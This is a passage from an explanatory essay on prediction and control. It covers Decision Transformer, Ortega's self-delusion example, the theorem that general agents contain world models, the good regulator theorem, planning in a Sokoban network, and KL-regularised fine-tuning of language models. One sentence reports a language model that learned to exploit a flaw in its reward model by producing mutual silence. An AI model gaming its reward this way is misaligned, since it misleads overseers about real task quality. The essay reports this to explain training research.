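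On standard robot tasks, dynamic programming usually did better, and it did much better in mazes where a good route had to be pieced together from erratic runs. Decision Transformer did best with a robot hand that learned to handle a pen from only 25 human demonstrations. Dynamic programming recovered when it had 5,000 expert runs. Conditioning on scores therefore seems most useful when the records are few and already good.

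### Taking a guess for knowledge

A model can also go wrong by misreading its own past actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

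A model trained on these records predicts the expert well. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. When the model chooses instead, it has no information about the prize, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. This choice enters its history in the same form as an expert's choice, so its random guess counts as evidence of the expert's knowledge. The model again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half.

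Similarly, if a model imitating the owner of the heated house happened to choose full heat, it would infer from its own choice that the night was freezing.

The repair is to treat the model's own actions as *interventions*, which means that they can affect what happens next but carry no evidence about what was already true. With $\theta$ for the prize's location, $a$ for the chosen box and $o$ for its contents, the two ways of updating are

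$$\text{expert's choice: } P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$\text{own choice: } P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ is the probability that an expert would choose this box if the prize were at $\theta$. Leaving it out keeps the probability that the prize is in this box at one half until the box is open. The contents still count as evidence, so a frog in box 1 shows that the prize is in box 2. Applying the rule requires knowing what causes what, because if a prize appeared in whichever box somebody chose, the choice would determine where the prize was.

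Over many rounds, the mistake can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues simulate five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert plays the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. A model that doesn't know which machine is best starts by giving each a probability of 20 percent. Suppose it picks machine 3 at random and loses. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall to 8 percent. But if the model treats its own choice as an expert's, the probability rises to 33 percent, because an expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best, while a loss is only three times as likely if it isn't. Each time the model plays machine 3 again and loses, it doubles the odds it gives that machine of being the best.

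They show three runs of 20 rounds for each way of updating. When the model conditioned on its own choices, it played the same bad machine 19 times in one run and mostly played another bad machine in a second. It settled on the best machine only in the third. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it played the best machine in 14 of the last 15 rounds across the three runs. This corrected policy is Thompson sampling, the exploration method that did well when a planner didn't know the odds.

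Ortega and colleagues regard conditioning on a goal as a version of the same error. The user chooses to request a high score, so the request gives no evidence about hidden facts. In the gambling game, a model that conditions on a score of 1 treats the request as evidence that the gamble paid off.

Decision Transformer is exposed to both forms of the error because its input includes its own past actions. With only the latest step as input, its score on Pong fell from 106.1 to 2.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer history helps the model identify which of the recorded players produced the actions. This inference helps prediction, but it misleads a controller if those players knew something the model cannot observe. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when observations are highly informative, as they are in Pong, where the screen shows nearly everything that matters.

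If an expert is available during training, the model can learn the right rule without anyone writing it down. The model predicts what the expert would do and then takes its own action. The expert reveals their choice, which is used to grade the prediction, and the run continues from the model's action. Over many runs, the model learns that its own past actions were not based on the expert's knowledge. Recordings alone do not allow this, because a recording does not show what the expert would do after an action different from the recorded one. Another recording that contains the model's action may come from a case where the prize was in the other box. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem that more recordings of the same kind would not solve.

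### Work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use and study conditioning on outcomes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a chapter on Decision Transformer and its successors. It calls trajectory stitching "the central limitation" and covers variants designed to deal with it. Theoretical work continues, for example in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025).

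The requested outcome can also be a goal or several scores. *RvS* (2021) treats reaching a goal and earning an average reward as two versions of the same input. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version that targets a list of scores, so a user can ask for several things at once. The underlying formula, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues analysed, does not by itself distinguish safe behaviour from lucky behaviour. Suppose that of 100 recorded drivers who sped, 95 arrived early and 5 crashed, while the careful drivers all arrived late. Every trip that was both early and free of a crash involved speeding, so a model asked for such a trip will speed, and will crash 5 percent of the time.

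## Recovering a model of the world from a goal-directed agent

The robot-arm system and Decision Transformer turn predictions into actions. The reverse would be to recover predictions from the behaviour of an agent that acts well. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a reason to doubt that this is always possible. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps sensing and reacting can behave intelligently without a model of its own. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out how the agent's environment behaves just by giving the agent goals and seeing how it starts to pursue them.

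### Which agents the theorem covers

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. The agent has at least two actions to choose from and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes.

The agent takes a goal as input. A simple goal is a state to reach or an action to take, whether now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal puts several simple goals in a fixed order, and the number of simple goals is its *depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, the robot does better to look for the engineer.

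The agent may fall short of the best possible agent by up to a fraction $\delta$, called the *failure rate*. If the best agent would reach a goal with probability 0.6 and $\delta$ is 0.2, this agent must reach it with probability at least 0.48. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. They assume nothing about its internal workings or training.

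### Finding a probability by setting goals

Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door between a corridor and a kitchen. From the corridor, it gets into the kitchen 30 percent of the time and otherwise stays where it is. To find this figure from the robot's choices, we give it a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can beep now, then push the door ten times and get through at most $k$ times. Or it can flash its lamp now, then push the door ten times and get through more than $k$ times. After each success it returns to the corridor, however long that takes.

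The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its only real decision is whether to beep or flash. The best choice depends on $k$:

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Flash |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Flash |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Beep |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Beep |

We raise $k$ from zero and note that the robot first beeps at 3. Dividing 3 by the ten tries gives an estimate of 0.3. The published algorithm subtracts half a try before dividing, which gives 0.25. An optimal robot would first beep at 3 only if the door's true chance were between about 0.26 and 0.36. With a hundred tries, it would first beep at 30, which narrows the range to between 0.296 and 0.306. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state produces a complete world model.

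The theorem limits the error for imperfect agents too. If $p$ is the true chance, $\hat p$ the estimate and $d$ the greatest depth at which the agent keeps to its failure rate, then

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(d-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A goal with ten tries at the door has depth 21, counting one part for the signal and two for each try. For an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.14 with ten tries and 0.05 with a hundred. An agent with a failure rate of one half might switch at 2, 3 or 4 in the ten-try version, so we can infer less about the door from its choices. Longer goals make up for this. Even with a failure rate of 99 percent, 8,400 tries would guarantee an error of at most 0.05, compared with 84 for an optimal agent.

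The procedure can miss rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, an optimal robot would bet on no successes in ten pushes, and so would a robot built on the assumption that the door never opens. Their choices would first differ at 693 pushes. An agent with a limited horizon can therefore be very competent even if its policy contains no information about unlikely outcomes.

The method resembles Savage's, which recovers probabilities from choices between bets, but it avoids the trouble with Carla and Dev. The observer sets the goal, and the agent either reaches it or doesn't, so the choice can't depend on a hidden difference in how much the agent values money. Savage's theorem concerns an agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong, whereas Richens and colleagues assume a guaranteed success rate, which ties the agent's choices to the true odds. If we assume only that the agent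 does well according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes.

The guarantee is hard to use because the observer needs to know the agent's failure rate, which compares the robot's success rate with that of the best possible robot. We can measure the robot's success rate by counting, but calculating the best possible rate requires the probabilities we were trying to find. We would have to infer the robot's competence from its record on other tasks.

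### Goals that end at the next step

The procedure fails for an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. Suppose the corridor has a second door to the kitchen. A robot that cares only about being in the kitchen at the next step should push whichever door is more likely to open. It makes the same choice whether the chances are 0.3 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for all such goals does not limit any single probability. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whatever those effects were.

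Goals with several steps require an agent to compare probabilities. Suppose we ask the robot either to get through the sticky door on its next push or to fail on its next two pushes. The first has a probability of 0.3 and the second has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the robot should choose the two failures. From that choice we can infer that the door opens less than 38 percent of the time, because at 38 percent the two alternatives are equally likely. A thermostat that turns on the heat below 20 degrees never has to make such a comparison, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a world model in it.

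### An experiment with twenty states

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler procedure that uses only runs of successes and runs of failures. For the sticky door, the robot chooses between aiming for ten failures in a row, which has a probability of 0.028, and aiming for $k$ successes in a row. Two successes have a probability of 0.09 and three have a probability of 0.027, so an optimal robot switches to the ten failures when $k$ reaches 3. The procedure's formula then gives an estimate of 0.28.

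The test environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with random probabilities and at most five possible results for each action in each state. Agents learned from records of random actions, between 500 and 10,000 steps long, and the researchers trained ten agents at each length. The table gives the mean error in the recovered probabilities for different lengths of training record and depths of goal:

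| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Increasing the depth of the goals beyond 50 reduced the error only slightly, presumably because most of the remaining error came from the agents themselves. An agent trained on 500 random steps has tried each action in each state only about five times. Agents with more training could handle deeper goals, and the mean error fell roughly as one over the square root of the depth at which they failed 4 percent of the time on average.

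Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The extraction procedure worked anyway, which suggests that good average performance can be enough for it to work. All these agents had learned an explicit model and used it to choose their actions. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover one from behaviour, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would acquire one.

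### Agents that choose at random or cannot see

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to randomising agents with a failure rate below one half. The limit is necessary for either-or questions like the ones about the door. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between beeping and flashing picks the better alternative half the time. If it then properly carries out whichever it picked, its chance of success is at least half the best robot's for every value of $k$. Its failure rate is therefore at most one half, although its choices contain no information about the door.

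If the failure rate is below one half, the robot must beep more often than it flashes once the odds favour beeping strongly enough, so the observer can look for the point where it switches from mostly flashing to mostly beeping. The estimate is less precise than for a robot that doesn't randomise. For the sticky door with a hundred tries and a failure rate of 20 percent, Cifuentes's formula gives a maximum error of 0.08 instead of 0.05.

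Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. Writing out a goal about the number of successes in ten tries means listing all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures, while a goal like "three successes in a row or ten failures in a row" requires only two. He proves that the probabilities can be recovered from how an agent acts on goals of this simpler kind, provided the agent has no randomness and a failure rate below one half, and that the error shrinks faster as the goals get longer. The agent can be much less general than Richens and colleagues had assumed.

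His result for agents that can't fully see their environment holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A blind robot that moves at random will eventually push the sticky door from the corridor ten times, and its success still depends on whether it beeped or flashed at the start. To choose well between beeping and flashing, the robot needs to know the door's odds but not its own location, and it can reach the goal without ever finding out that it has.

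This works because the goals refer to the true states. If they referred only to what the robot observes, and every state looked the same, the robot could be optimal without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking a long time might also make the result false, since moving at random would no longer be optimal.

I think the blind robot shows how unusual the theorem's goals are. They are close to quiz questions about probabilities, answered with a beep or a flash. An agent that can answer such questions correctly about every action obviously has the information in a world model. We can conclude less from the theorem about a robot that reliably fetches coffee but can't take a bet on how often a door will stick. Richens and colleagues suggest that many other sets of tasks would also be enough, but leave identifying them to future work.

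### Environment, goal and policy

Any two of environment, goal and policy help to determine the third. Planning finds a policy from the environment and the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the environment and the policy. The theorem by Richens and colleagues adds the third case, recovering the environment from the policy and the goals.

Fully inferring a reward usually requires seeing the agent act optimally in several environments, and recovering an environment usually requires seeing it pursue several goals. The observer in the opening section couldn't tell the heated room from one that loses heat twice as fast and has a heater twice as strong, because both need the same heater settings to stay at 20 degrees. A second goal would distinguish them. If it is 8 degrees outside and we ask for a rise from 20 to 20.5 degrees in ten minutes, the original room's controller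 uses 85 percent of full heat and the other uses 72.5 percent.

The recovered model gives the probability of each next state after an action, but a state may combine several facts, such as whether a window is open and whether a room is draughty. Even with more goals, the probabilities don't show whether one of these facts causes the other at the same moment. Richens and Everitt found in an earlier paper that an agent needs this causal knowledge if it has to adapt to changes in the environment itself.

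Richens and colleagues hope people could extract a model from an AI system that knows some field better than they do, and use the model to check whether the system's plans are safe. That would require far better extraction methods, because even a room with 20 on-off switches has about a million states, and so about a trillion pairs of states to ask about for each action.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

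The cyberneticists Conant and Ashby had concluded more broadly, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), that a regulator must model the system it regulates to be both as successful and as simple as possible. They took this to show that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

Conant and Ashby define success as keeping the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible, so that the same thing happens nearly every time. Suppose that on a cold day, high heat brings a house to 20 degrees and low heat brings it to 12. On a mild day, high heat brings it to 28 and low heat brings it to 20. A regulator that varied its setting on cold days would get 20 degrees on some and 12 on others. It could lower the entropy by producing whichever of those temperatures is already more common overall more often, so an optimal regulator never varies the outcome for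 the same kind of day. If two settings give the same outcome on the same kind of day, the regulator needs only one of them. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has one fixed setting for each kind of day.

Conant and Ashby call that list of days and settings a model. It contains no forecast, and it needn't distinguish between days. If a cellar stays at 12 degrees in all weathers, a heater that is always off counts as a perfect regulator because the temperature never varies, and its "model" assigns "off" to every day. The measure of success also gives a house that is always at 12 degrees the same score as one that is always at 20.

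Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, and describe those as unnecessarily complex. This contradicts the "every" in their title. A comment on *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes John Wentworth as saying the paper has perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2021) proposes a repair that replaces minimum entropy with maximum expected utility and allows the regulator to have imperfect knowledge.

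An example in Conant and Ashby's paper is a better argument for prediction than their theorem. A cow has a reflex that produces heat when its blood cools. But when icy air blows past it, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because its nervous system also responds to cold at the skin. This response gives the cow an early warning, as the gunner's forecast of the aircraft's position does for him. A regulator that responds only to errors can never remove all variation, but one that responds to their cause may be able to.

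Control engineers have a more rigorous result called the *internal model principle*, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must, under suitable conditions, contain a copy of the process that generates them. To cancel a steady current, for example, the boat's autopilot has to store an estimate of the current's speed that stays constant, as the current does. For a tidal current, it would need an estimate that rises and falls with the tide.

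The copy here is of the disturbance, and the principle requires a copy only for cancelling the disturbance perfectly. In Powers's account of the elbow, the strong feedback loop got within one degree of its target without one.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) repairs the theorem by changing what counts as a model. Take a thermostat that switches the heater on at 20 degrees and off at 24, in a room that warms or cools by one degree a minute. Once it is running, the heater is on only when the room is between 20 and 23 degrees, and off only when it is between 21 and 24. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as a belief that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees. These attributed beliefs change with each reading as a reasoner's would, except that the thermostat does not store most of what the reading reveals.

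Virgo and colleagues prove that such an interpretation exists for any deterministic system that can keep itself and its surroundings within a chosen set of good states. The interpretation can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the only belief an observer can attribute to it is the unchanging one that the door is where it should be. Virgo and colleagues credit *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) with a related result, but that result requires a controller that can fully observe what it controls.

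Their theorem covers every good regulator because it requires little of a model. The observer chooses the system's boundary, goal and interpretation, so different observers may attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat. Richens and colleagues require much more of the agent, which lets them recover actual probabilities from it. A doorstop would not meet their requirements, because nobody can give it a new goal.

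### Planning inside an agent trained without a model

Even when a policy encodes an accurate world model, the agent may not use it. The policy could be an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and history. We could extract the sticky door's 30 percent from the table, but a robot following it would only look up entries. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy contains this information, which the agent may not use for planning. Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out how it chooses its actions.

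Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. The network is *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no explicit world model or search procedure. It learned by reinforcement over 250 million steps. Earlier researchers had found that networks of this kind play better with extra time to compute before moving. Planning could explain the improvement, but so could learned rules of thumb.

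Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read two predictions about each square of the board from the network's internal activity. The first is whether the player will step onto the square again, and from which direction. The second is whether the player will push a box off it, and which way. The probes did far better than similar ones that received only the picture of the board, so the network had worked out much of the answer itself.

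Together, the predictions for all the squares usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched the network build several of these paths at once, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one example, it started with an obvious route for a box, detected that the route was impossible and replaced it with a longer one. The network began to benefit from extra computing time at the same stage of training when these plans appeared.

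A probe can find information that the network doesn't use to make decisions, so the researchers also altered the plans inside the network. They report that this could steer the agent into forming and carrying out plans they chose, which is stronger evidence of planning than the probes alone. But the evidence comes from one network in a game with no chance or hidden information. The network's design also suits the task, because its internal units form a grid that matches the board and it does three rounds of computation before each move.

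The probes recovered less than the world model described in Richens and colleagues' theorem. They reveal the agent's predictions of where it will push the boxes, but not what would happen after every other possible move. Brooks was right that designers don't have to build in a model, and agents of this kind have even outperformed MuZero at Sokoban. But this network learned to represent where the boxes would go before it moved them, so its success is poor evidence that intelligent behaviour is possible without representations.

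## Language models: from predicting text to completing tasks

The Sokoban network learned to plan from rewards alone. A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, learns first to predict text and then to earn rewards, so we can see what each kind of training adds to the same network.

Suppose someone writes on a forum that their printer won't print. For simplicity, assume that 70 percent of the people who answer such posts write "Same here" and the other 30 percent write "Check the tray".

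### From forecast to writing

Developers call the first stage *pretraining*. A program splits a huge collection of text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the model to raise this score.

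This is the logarithmic score from the discussion of forecasters, so a model does best by giving every continuation its true frequency. If it gives "Check the tray" 30 percent, it averages −0.61 per reply, and if it gives 50 percent, it averages −0.69. Scoring the model token by token gives the same total as scoring whole replies.

To produce a reply, a program draws a token at random from the model's forecast, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This turns the forecast into an action. During pretraining, the forecast could be wrong because a person had already written the next token. When the model writes, the program draws the next token from the forecast itself, so there is no separate answer for the forecast to match. The printer model has no printer, but it would still post "Same here" to seven people in ten.

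### Simulating people who steer

Most of the people who wrote the training text were trying to achieve something, so predicting their text well requires taking their aims into account. On one common view, a pretrained model therefore simulates authors. It continues the opening of a tenant's letter to a landlord with arguments for a lower rent, and the opening of the landlord's reply with arguments for a higher one. In each letter, the simulated author steers toward the outcome they want, but the network that wrote both letters favours neither outcome.

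The simulation works by conditioning. Suppose technicians write 20 percent of the forum's replies and say "Check the tray" in 90 percent of them, while everyone else says it in 15 percent of theirs. Overall, 30 percent of replies say it. If the text so far gives good evidence that a technician is writing, the model's forecast for "Check the tray" rises from 30 percent toward 90 percent. A user can steer such a model by writing the start of a document that probably continues in a useful way.

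The model's own output can also mislead it. If the program happens to draw "Check the tray" for an ordinary reply, the probability that the author is a technician rises from 20 to 60 percent, and the model continues in a technician's confident voice. As in the example of the prize and the frog, the model treats a random choice as evidence that the author knows something.

The abilities a predictor needs depend on whom it predicts. In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a transcript that records a student's question to a physics professor and the professor's answer, but not the silent thinking in between. To predict the answer, a model has to work out how the professor will understand the question, what he knows about physics and how he will apply it. They conclude that a model that can predict a new answer the first time it appears must be able to reason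 about new physics at least as well as the professor.

That conclusion is hard to dispute if its condition holds, but pretraining rewards such an ability only slightly. Suppose five tokens in a 1,000-token transcript depend on the physics. A model that can do the physics assigns each correct token a probability of 90 percent, while a model that can only imitate how physicists talk assigns each 10 percent. The total difference is $5\ln 9$, or about 11 units of log score, which averages about 0.01 per token. A model could come very close to the best average score without doing the physics, so researchers have to test for the ability directly. Pretraining also rewards a model for reproducing people's errors. If a struggling student gives the next answer in a text, the best prediction includes the student's likely mistakes.

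Yudkowsky and Soares add that training for pure prediction would probably lead a model to steer eventually. They expect the model to need internal parts that direct its attention to the relevant aspects of a problem, though this is steering only in a broad sense. They also point out that a predictor can often predict better by acting on the world, as a scientist does in designing an experiment. Pretraining can't reward such actions, because the recorded text stays the same whatever the model predicts. The incentive could arise only where people see a forecast and respond to it, as may happen with models trained to forecast events.

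*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that the label "next-token predictor", which people sometimes use to dismiss language models, describes their training and tells us little about the resulting networks. Similarly, evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. The essay cites research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents its distance along the line as a position on a spiral curve in six dimensions, and it compares such quantities by rotating the curves.

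Anthropic's researchers also found that a model writing rhyming verse considers words for the end of a line before it starts the line. They could change the line by altering those candidate words inside the network, which resembles the experiment that changed the Sokoban network's plans. But the model had also had later training, so the finding doesn't show that prediction alone produced the planning.

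### Rewarding whole replies

According to *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, developers trained GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 only to predict text, but now train models further by reinforcement learning. The model writes a complete reply, a program or a person scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, ChatGPT may be able to predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word, but it will often write a different punchline because earlier training penalised swearing.

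For a maths problem, a program can compute the reward by checking the final answer. Most replies have no such check, so developers ask people which of two replies they prefer and train a *reward model* to predict their choices. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, give the usual assumption, which is that people prefer reply $A$ to reply $B$ with probability

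$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If the rewards for two replies differ by 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring reply 73 percent of the time. The goal of steering therefore comes from another predictor, which can also make mistakes. The people it learns from often disagree. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two studies in which annotators agreed with each other 68 and 72 percent of the time.

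Suppose "Check the tray" earns a reward of 1 and "Same here" earns 0. A model trained only to maximise reward would write "Check the tray" every time. That is fine for a question about a printer, but a model asked for a poem would give everyone the same top-scoring poem. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse* and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen repetitive and less fluent text after such training in translation, summarisation, story writing and other tasks.

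To prevent this, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If $\pi_0$ gives the pretrained model's probabilities and $\pi$ the new ones, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The solution is

$$\pi(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

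With $\beta$ at 0.5, "Same here" keeps its weight of 0.7, and the weight of "Check the tray" rises from 0.3 to $0.3\times e^2$, or 2.22. Dividing by the total of 2.92 gives them probabilities of 0.24 and 0.76. Moving a small amount of probability from "Same here" to "Check the tray" raises the average reward by that amount. It raises the penalty by that amount times $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which the odds have already risen. The two increases are equal when the odds have risen by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, here 7.4, as they have at 0.76, so training should stop there. The average reward minus the penalty is then 0.54, compared with 0.30 if the model did not change and 0.40 if it always wrote "Check the tray".

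A $\beta$ of 2 would raise the probability of the useful reply to only 41 percent, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 would raise it to 99.99 percent. Todorov's boat controller solved the same problem, with the boat's drift in place of the pretrained model. As in the boat problem, a probability that starts at zero stays at zero.

The new model helps more people with their printers but is worse at predicting real forum replies. Its average log score on those replies fell from −0.61 to −1.08.

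### Reading the reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution as an application of Bayes' rule. A hypothetical inspector approves every "Check the tray" reply and, since $e^{-2}$ is 0.135, 13.5 percent of the "Same here" replies. Of 1,000 replies from the pretrained model, the inspector would approve 300 that say "Check the tray" and about 95 that say "Same here", so 76 percent of the approved replies say "Check the tray". The trained model gives the two replies in the same proportions as this approved set. This is Levine's construction, which treats success as already observed, and the pretrained model supplies the prior probabilities. A developer could get the same result without further training by discarding the replies that the inspector rejects, which Korbak and colleagues treat as another way to carry out the same inference.

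On this reading, a reward also changes which authors the model simulates. Technicians write 60 percent of the "Check the tray" replies and only 3 percent of the others. When the reward raises "Check the tray" to 76 percent of replies, the share of replies in a technician's voice rises from 20 to 46 percent, even though sounding like a technician was never rewarded. If training reaches the optimum, traits that occurred together in the text still occur together after one of them is rewarded.

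Korbak and colleagues go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for this kind of training. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty ruins a language model, while methods that match a target distribution work well without maximising any reward. The mathematics supports them, but the "evidence" here differs from ordinary evidence such as a thermometer reading. When a thermometer falls, the physics of the room determines how probable the reading is with the window open or shut. Nobody observed that the printer reply was good, and no fact about printers makes 0.5 the correct value of $\beta$. Developers chose both the reply's reward and $\beta$, so although conditioning computes the new policy, the goal still comes from outside.

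The equation also describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. It cites a finding that, at a given distance, the penalty raised the reward model's scores but not true quality.

A small divergence does not guarantee familiar behaviour either. Suppose the pretrained model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to an odd pattern starting, but a very high probability to it continuing once it has started. Adopting the pattern adds a divergence of about 14 at the start and almost nothing afterwards, however long the conversation lasts. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) reports an experiment in which a language model played a teacher and was allowed a total divergence of 10 or 20 per episode.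 It learned to bring about mutual silence, which exploited a flaw in the reward model. With an allowance of 10 it couldn't do this reliably, but its attempts used nearly all of the allowance.

### When users and tools respond

The Bayesian reading is exact when the model writes alone, because the model's choices are the only source of randomness. After the program draws a token, the new state is the old text plus that token. *Q♯* (2025) therefore treats this stage of training as a special case of decision problems without randomness in the environment. Conditioning on a good reply changes the probabilities of its tokens, and the model controls all of these probabilities.

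A conversation also contains the user's messages, and the record of an agent using tools contains web pages and error reports. Suppose a support model is initially equally likely to suggest checking the tray or reinstalling the driver. Checking the tray always earns a reward of 0.6. Reinstalling earns 1 if the customer succeeds, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise. With $\beta$ at 0.1, weighting whole conversations by $e^{r/\beta}$ makes the model suggest reinstalling 96 percent of the time. This happens because the weighting also raises the customer's chance of success from 50 percent to over 99.99 percent, which training the model cannot do. This is the same optimistic inference that appeared in planning.

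Levine's correction also applies to the support model, which suggests reinstalling 27 percent of the time when the customer's odds are held fixed. Training on real conversations with a penalty on the model's own tokens aims at this corrected policy, because the average includes the customers who failed. Methods that apply the formula for a single reply to an entire conversation produce a policy that relies on luck.

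Xiong and colleagues extended *direct preference learning*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse transcripts without a separate reward model, to tasks with several turns. They found an extra term that depends on how unpredictable the responses the model receives are. Their models solve maths problems by writing and running code, and the same code gives the same output every time, so the term is zero and the method works without it. Training this way raised one model's accuracy on a set of school-level problems from 77.5 to 83.9 percent. They warn that leaving out the term biases the method when the responses come from a person or another language model.

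*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies the Bayesian reading to models that outsiders can use but not retrain. Its program runs several attempts at a task side by side, estimates how well each is going, drops the weak ones and copies the strong ones. This method beat prompting on three sets of tasks, and with enough attempts it beat a standard form of reinforcement learning. It treats the environment's responses as part of the policy, so it also favours attempts in which the environment happened to respond well. This does no harm in a simulated shop or laboratory, because the program can discard an unlucky attempt. A support model talking to a customer has only one attempt, so it can't discard an unlucky one.

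Randomness in the environment also weakens a guarantee about what the pretrained model's samples cover. In *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, Liu (2026) explains that when a model writes alone, the optimal policy makes no text more than $e^{H/\beta}$ times as probable as the pretrained model does, where $H$ is the largest total reward. For the printer replies, this limit is 7.4, so samples from the pretrained model include everything the optimal policy would write reasonably often. The argument fails when the environment is random, and Liu proves a weaker bound for that case.

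### Shared mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that forecasts converge while aims do not. Researchers can partly test this by putting the same questions to language models trained by different companies.

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so agreement on wrong answers is better evidence of what else they share. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing among the wrong options. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from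 different companies and had different designs.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. Every model chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 of the 37 did so on six others. In an October 2026 test of 15 models on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote among the models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

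Forecasts do seem to converge, then, but a shared world can explain only why models agree on true answers, not why they choose the same false ones. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, because anyone can fall for a trick option, and because accurate models will agree on the true answer when the answer key is wrong. The rest probably comes from similarities between the models. Kim and colleagues suggest that similar internal representations could explain their results. They cite Jha and colleagues (2025), who could translate the lists of numbers that one model uses for text into those of another, and Wolfram and Schein (2025), who found consistent patterns of activity at similar depths in different networks.

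### Similar preferences

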